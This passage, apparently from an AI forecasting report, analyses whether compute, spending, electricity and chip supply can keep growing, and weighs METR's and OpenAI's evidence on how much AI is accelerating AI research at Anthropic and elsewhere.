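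Growth in task length might also follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR rejects this fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to forecast with an S-curve, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling. On a standard S-curve that levels off at 2,000 hours, growth when the horizon is 40 hours is only 2 percent slower than on a true exponential, which is far too little to detect in METR's data. Growth would not slow by half until the horizon reached 1,000 hours. A forecaster who wants warning of a slowdown before then has to look at what companies are putting into AI, especially chips and money.

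## Whether growth in computing power and spending can continue

AI companies have increased the compute they use for their largest language-model training runs about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The world's supply of AI chips and spending on them have grown much more slowly. The table gives Epoch AI's latest growth rates.

| Input | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
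|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | 5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| Computing power at the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 8 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 20 months |

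The hyperscalers that lead the construction of data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) spend 1.7 times as much on chips each year as the year before, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power. Together, these increases roughly account for the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of chips sold. Training compute has grown faster than that because the leading AI companies took a rising share of the world's chips and trained each model for longer.

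Neither computing power nor spending can keep growing indefinitely. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, as it did in 2025, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they will reach that share in three years, around the end of 2028.

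After that, the two companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if world spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending would still add chips every year.

The fivefold figure has a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. It is less certain for recent models because AI companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025.

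### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which many later forecasts relied on. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. It also found that electricity and chip production would probably limit growth before training data did.

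The study has held up well so far. Training compute has grown at least as fast as the fourfold yearly rate it considered. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, so growth could slow to threefold a year and still be fast enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the main trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

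The study's focus on a single enormous training run is dated. Companies now use much of their compute for experiments and serving customers, so their total supply matters more than the size of any one run.

### Money

AI companies sign contracts for compute years in advance, while many of their customers can leave at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch at Anthropic, which gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract but had promised its cloud suppliers at least $475 billion. In the prospectus for its November share sale, it said that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects revenue growth to slow.

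Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, based on the updated filing of 2 November, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth at the third-quarter rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, compared with 35 at the second-quarter rate. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so competition can hold back revenue even while customers use more AI.

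Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed compute rented on short contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

How long spending can keep growing depends on revenue, as a rough calculation for Anthropic shows. The company now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If its compute spending quadruples again over the next year, it will reach $160 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold to pay for that compute, even with nothing left for staff. Revenue growth at the third-quarter pace would easily be enough. If revenue only doubled, Anthropic would have to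 borrow, sell more shares or buy less compute.

Anthropic can afford a bad year, but the danger comes later, when most of its spending commitments fall due. Its filing lists $895.4 billion of future commitments, about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, but only $70 billion is due within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sale then raised about $91.6 billion before fees, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026).

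Lenders have been willing to help pay for more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which it doesn't back.

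The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for the next year or two, but there is less evidence about what would happen in a downturn. Most of the lenders were relying partly on guarantees from Broadcom or Google, and in a downturn both companies would lose chip or cloud sales while having to honour those guarantees.

The hyperscalers have less room to increase spending than they used to. Their capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent, so Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports. Financial analysts expect the growth to stop after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts total spending at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1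 trillion in 2027, then roughly level until 2030.

If spending stays level, purchases of computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve, about 50 percent a year. Todd expects the same rate from 2029, though he derives it from limits on chip-making. But analysts could be too cautious. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. By July, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion. Todd points out that expert forecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year.

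### Electricity

AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the power used by the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold.

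Computing power grows faster than electricity use because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate and the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity it uses will nearly double each year. Three years of doubling would raise that use from 30 gigawatts to 240, about half of what the United States uses on average. Electricity could therefore plausibly become a serious limit around the end of the decade, as Patel used to argue.

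The price of power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the initial cost over five years, running costs come to about a tenth of the total, so a company could pay twice the usual price for power without much effect on its plans. But it can't easily buy a site that already has permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic's partners got around this by working with several developers, who are building at five sites at once.

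### Chips and memory

Epoch AI found that AI chip production in 2025 was limited mainly by shortages of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The factories that make the processors were a lesser limit. This also matched the 2024 study, which had named both shortages as likely constraints. Memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

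The total computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. A single supplier can grow faster for a quarter. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

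Growth in raw computing power may also understate growth in useful supply. Over a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. This helps companies that want to deploy agents more than it helps those planning larger training runs. But Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run only 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they were based on leading models, compared with billions based on smaller open models. If most remote jobs needed a leading model, a shortage of memory could delay their automation even after AI had learned to do them.

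### Construction and training time

Companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. If its compute grows fourfold each year, a company that starts building today has to plan for about 18 times its present compute, or double that if construction takes six months longer. Investors therefore have to commit money based on revenue that won't exist for two years. Epoch AI (2025) suggested that longer lead times might slow the growth of compute for this reason.

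The sites already planned are large but may not be large enough to sustain the recent growth in computing power. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds it, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the trend continues, the record will reach the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion is due to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, so another site would have to be considerably larger to stay on the trend. Companies can also train one model across several sites, in which case the record for a single site matters less.

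Training time is closer to its limit. The length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. Companies will reach nine months around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). If they then stop lengthening their runs and change nothing else, annual growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). They could make up the difference by training on more chips at once, but this again raises the problems of money and supply.

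### Training data and environments

The 2024 study described data as the least certain of the possible limits it covered, because nobody knew whether AI-generated text could replace human writing. Reinforcement learning has since eased this problem in subjects where a computer can check the answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026.

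Training AI to do bookkeeping or management requires different data from training it to code. Someone has to build training environments, with realistic practice tasks and standards for good work, and a company that doubles its chips doesn't automatically double its supply of these environments. A shortage of them could therefore delay remote-work automation without slowing progress in coding. Such a shortage is harder to forecast than a shortage of chips because there is no public count of training environments comparable to chip sales figures.

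### What a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much less compute would delay AI's progress on long tasks. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve, which rises with experimental compute, *E*. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder than the last, and λ measures how much extra experiments help.

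If experimental compute stops growing, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Efficiency can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing, and in the long run it grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows AI progress in two ways, because companies have less compute for training and also find algorithmic improvements more slowly.

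Whitfill and his co-authors note that both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. Under their equations, this can happen only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, which they estimate at about 1.37. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Suppose, in round numbers, that training and experimental compute both grow fourfold a year and algorithms also improve fourfold a year. Effective compute then doubles four times a year, and the time horizon doubles every 6.6 months. If compute doubles once a year instead of twice, algorithmic progress also slows to one doubling a year, and the time horizon takes 13 months to double.

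The same rule applies to the recent, faster pace of one doubling every four months. At that pace, going from a 16-hour horizon to one working month takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months. If the growth rate of compute had halved in April 2026, each doubling would take eight months, and all 3.4 would take about 27. AI would reach a horizon of one working month in July 2028 instead of May 2027.

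### The Llama and Qwen test and the projected delays

To test part of this, the authors used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. The theory predicts that time horizon plotted against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, will form a straight line with the same slope for both families.

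After allowing for the different starting levels of each model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation across 30 data points, which covered about a ten-thousandfold range of compute. The line flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the largest. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95 percent.

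The test has two weaknesses. The authors estimated Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also bears only on the first equation, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve. It therefore remains an assumption that slower growth in computing power would also slow improvement in algorithms.

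The authors based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays would be longer, and even a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

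These dates assume the old doubling time of about seven months. If the doubling time is four months instead, AI reaches several of the same milestones before compute slows, and the delays are much shorter. For example, a one-year time horizon at 80 percent reliability, Kokotajlo's level for an Automated Coder, would arrive around May 2029 if the four-month pace continued. If growth in compute falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year in January 2029, it would arrive around March 2030 under the same rule, ten months later.

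The model also leaves out the software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. Its second equation has no term for labour, so in the model a million automated researchers would discover nothing extra without more chips. The paper acknowledges this and says the model applies only until such a loop begins. Someone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 could therefore accept the whole argument and still disregard its dates for the 2030s.

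### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

AI companies' spending suggests that experiments matter a great deal to them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. It also rented compute at high short-term prices rather than wait for cheaper capacity. This spending is good evidence that more compute helps research, but not that algorithms would stop improving without it.

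The historical record can't settle the matter, because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew together. Even the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' model puts it at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

The recent speed-up in the growth of time horizons fits their rule badly. The doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. Under strict proportionality, training compute would have had to grow about 17-fold a year, but Epoch AI still estimates fivefold growth. Reasoning models probably account for much of the gap. Progress doesn't have to follow compute closely from year to year, because a new method can get more from the same compute. But companies also made a one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning during this period.

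An appendix to the slowdown paper adds human researchers to the second equation. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms and experimental compute one-third, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. In this version, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. Compute has a large effect despite its smaller weight because it has been growing much faster than OpenAI's staff, which grows only about 1.6-fold a year, and because it also determines how large a model the company can train.

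In that version, AI could make up the loss. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, then by the appendix's figures, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, for time horizons to keep growing at their old pace. No company could hire people that fast, so almost all of the growth would have to come from AI. The formula also assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily. If it can't, even sevenfold growth won't be enough.

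## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can make up for slower growth in chips and staff only if it speeds up research a great deal, and AI companies are the obvious place to look for that speedup. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November 2026, as did OpenAI's latest data on its own researchers. AI does far more of the work at both companies than it did a year ago, but the evidence from the two companies points to very different estimates of how much this speeds up research.

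### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

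The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models are included. Released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Earlier in the year, Todd considered whether that jump was just one data point, caused by a large increase in compute. That now looks less likely, because the later internal models also fit the faster trend and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

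The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, its past progress was faster than it looked, and 1.4 is more accurate. The 1.9 estimate is more accurate if competitors' scores are misleading because they tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR leaves both possibilities open. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so the score increasingly depends on the few hard ones.

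### What caused the acceleration, and what Anthropic withheld

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast if its effect multiplies with the other causes, or 1.8 times as fast if it adds to them. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

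People still run AI research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published AECI figures show that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but not why. The 80 percent figure therefore rests largely on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders can't examine. People who saw that evidence disagreed about parts of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

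Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. This reason is believable, but it covers exactly the information that would separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic had conflicting interests, because faster progress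 might attract buyers for the shares it was about to sell but also brought the company closer to a threshold in its safety policy.

### Anthropic's threshold

As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

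Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up research moved toward a factor of 2 during 2026. In April it said the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's staff also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

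In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the threshold can be met on the basis of expectations, the announcement doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the pace.

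### OpenAI's data

OpenAI's agents now finish 46 percent of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, double the 23 percent they finished in March. This average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Part of the rise since March may also come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

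OpenAI's September data show that in mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Until June, the agents' total running time had been below that of the human staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. That suggests AI is useful, but its effect on output could still be small. If a researcher and the chips for their experiments cost $1 million a year, a 15 percent gain in output would be worth the $150,000.

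More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents take over the rest. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and gave no help with the other half, the researcher could at most double their output.

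OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says its compute had also grown significantly, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to AI.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. Those answers imply a much smaller effect than METR's estimate seems to require.

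### From coding to overall progress

Uplift has to be much larger than acceleration because AI helps with only part of a researcher's work, researchers' labour is only part of what goes into better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of what makes AI improve. Kwa (2026) calculated the effect of the first of these from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. By the second quarter of 2026 they were adding eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024, a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and combines code and other work with a standard formula from economics:

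uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Ryan Greenblatt's rule, which Kwa also uses, then combines labour with experimental compute:

research speed = uplift^0.55 × (experimental compute relative to trend)^0.45

With experimental compute on trend, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling research speed would take an uplift of 3.52, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to automate more than 90 percent of coding.

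In the round numbers used earlier, effective compute doubles 3.6 times a year, with 2 doublings from training compute and 1.6 from better algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast and training compute grows as before, the total becomes 2 + (1.6 × 1.77) = 4.8 doublings a year, or 1.34 times the old pace. An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up overall progress by about a third. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

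| Uplift | Experimental compute | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | on trend | 1.16× | 1.07× |
| 2.83 | on trend | 1.77× | 1.34× |
| 2.83 | twice the trend level | 2.42× | 1.63× |
| 4 | on trend | 2.14× | 1.51× |
| 5.6 | on trend | 2.58× | 1.7× |
| 8.5 | on trend | 3.25× | 2× |

By this calculation, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers 5.6 times as fast to account for the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues infer. If Anthropic also doubled the compute for experiments, half that speedup would produce nearly the same acceleration, so the estimate depends heavily on whether its researchers got extra chips.

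Cotra reaches a similar result with equal weights for labour and experimental compute. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. With these weights, the uplift required is the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift needed today may be about 10, with wide uncertainty. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would usually help less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

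### How much the extra code is worth

Kwa's uplift figure of 2.83 changes little with the assumption about how well extra code can replace other work. If code is of little use without more thinking and discussion, researchers would move their time out of coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. The time saved would give an uplift of 2.75. At the other extreme, if code can replace most other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. Producing 4.2 times as much code per hour would then be enough to explain the eightfold rise, and the uplift would be 3.07.

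The quality of the code is a bigger problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is rough. People also now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that displays their agents' work. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Also adjusting for the extra lines AI writes lowers it to about 2.

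Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give an uplift of roughly 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. It is easy to get a lower figure. If AI's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains has almost no value, the useful increase is only about 2.2-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.5. But Kwa's calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the calculated uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

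### Whether extra chips explain part of it

Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first but later became less comfortable doing so. His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's full model, if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's contribution.

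He also thinks it very likely that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips, because more productive researchers make better use of them. By Greenblatt's rule, if research goes 1.77 times as fast, an extra chip is also worth 1.77 times as much. Anthropic's willingness to pay high short-term prices for compute fits this.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers have enough ideas to use more chips whenever they get them. New security rules cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved enough other work onto the freed chips to offset about 85 percent of the fall.

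The part of the acceleration that came from extra chips would fade if chips became scarce, even if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. Crediting AI for those chips is therefore reasonable as an account of what happened, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. METR's staff also saw internal data on compute and may have allowed for the extra chips in their 80 percent figure, but readers can't check this from the published report.

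### What researchers say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. By October the reported uplift had reached 12x, compared with a median of 4x in a March survey of 130 employees. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that their results are surprisingly close to the tenfold uplift she had worked out from METR's estimate.

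Tadepalli had earlier used an uplift of 7 to explain an acceleration of about 1.6. He now finds an uplift of 7 implausible because, under Greenblatt's rule, a company with that uplift would rather lose 91 percent of its experimental compute than give up its AI. It would also rather dismiss 98 percent of its researchers, if quadrupling a team is worth only as much as doubling each member's speed.

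The same reasoning gives an estimate of uplift from OpenAI's survey. A team that loses 30 percent of its compute works at 0.7^0.45 = 0.85 times its former speed. An uplift of about 1.3 would offset that loss, and nearly the same uplift would offset losing 40 percent of headcount. In Greenblatt's full model, an uplift of that size speeds up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, but not that much higher.

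But OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.6 times as fast, their total uplift would be about 2.1. This only partly reconciles the estimates, because METR's question is also about what changed after October 2025. By Kwa's formula, the growth in Anthropic's code implies that uplift rose from 1.6 in late 2025 to 2.8 by mid-2026. That is a 1.8-fold rise in about six months, compared with 1.3-fold in nearly a year at OpenAI. Either Anthropic gets more out of AI than OpenAI does, or much of its extra code is worth little.

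People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, some developers refused to work without AI, so it calls the new data very weak evidence of how much the tools help now. In May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

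The form of the question probably matters too. Tadepalli suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would not say they were 1,100 percent more productive. Even an honest answer can mislead. Tadepalli says he wrote his analysis of METR's report in eight hours instead of perhaps a full week, a fivefold speedup, but that this was an unusual burst of work. OpenAI avoids some of these problems by asking researchers what they would give up instead of asking for a number, though they may be reluctant to say they would trade away their colleagues. That reluctance can't explain the whole result, since the answer about compute implies the same uplift.

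Tadepalli's two adjustments, 1.24 for experimental compute and 1.11 for uplift, multiply to about 1.4. That matches METR's estimate when it included every developer's models, but is well below its other estimate of 1.9. If 1.9 is right and extra experiments account for a factor of 1.24, something else must account for the remaining factor of 1.5. By the calculation in the table, uplift would have to be about 4 to produce that factor, which is what Anthropic's staff reported in March.

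### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli sees the gap between AI companies narrowing, but if AI now drives research, the company with the best internal AI should be pulling ahead. By November, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models were competitive with the leaders. Six months earlier, its best public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Tadepalli had stopped counting DeepMind among the leaders. DeepMind's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

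This is weaker evidence than the OpenAI survey. Anthropic and OpenAI may have much better models that they haven't released, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A company that is behind can also catch up partly by adopting ideas that others have already tested, and DeepMind's researchers have capable AI of their own to help them. So DeepMind's return is evidence against the idea that a small lead in AI quickly becomes permanent, but it is less useful for judging whether AI has made all three companies faster.

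Mowshowitz was surprised that others found METR's result surprising, since Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 in September. Greenblatt, whose model both Cotra and Tadepalli use, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's estimate is well above that range, and the estimate Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey is slightly below it.

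### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could answer Tadepalli's main objection by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown relative to the earlier trend. An index would show this without revealing how many chips it has. If experimental compute stayed on trend, the acceleration must have had another cause.

Estimates of algorithmic progress would be even more useful, and Anthropic has them. They were among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and training compute has grown as usual, algorithms must be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability would then fall about 17-fold in a year, instead of threefold. A difference that large should be easy to detect by training a new model to match last year's and measuring the compute it takes. Detecting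 it would show that research had sped up, but not whether AI or extra experiments were responsible.

To separate those two causes, a company could run a trial in which it randomly picks some teams to use a year-old model for a few weeks and gives other teams more chips for their experiments. Researchers would probably object less to an older model than METR's developers did to having no AI at all. The results would be hard to judge because the value of a research idea can take months to become clear. Giving several teams the same measurable goal, such as cutting the cost of a training run, would make the comparison easier but would leave out research with less clear goals.

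Anthropic could also ask its staff OpenAI's question about giving up compute or colleagues. If they too answered 30 or 40 percent, the emoji polls would look badly inflated. If they said they would give up 80 percent of their compute, the implied uplift would be about 3.7, and the two companies really would differ. Checking the code would be easier. Anthropic could have an AI remove unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do, then see how much of the eightfold increase remained.

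If chip supplies tighten, the pace of AI progress over the next year will also help show whether AI is speeding up research. If AECI kept rising at the new rate while experimental compute grew no faster than it used to, better AI would be the most likely reason.

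## Whether skill in coding and research carries over to remote jobs

Even if METR is right that AI accounts for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, that does not directly show when AI will be able to replace a bookkeeper, a paralegal or a sales manager. Two forecasters can agree that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and still give dates for remote-work automation that are ten years apart if they disagree about how useful a SAR's skills are outside AI research and how quickly it could learn the other skills remote jobs require.

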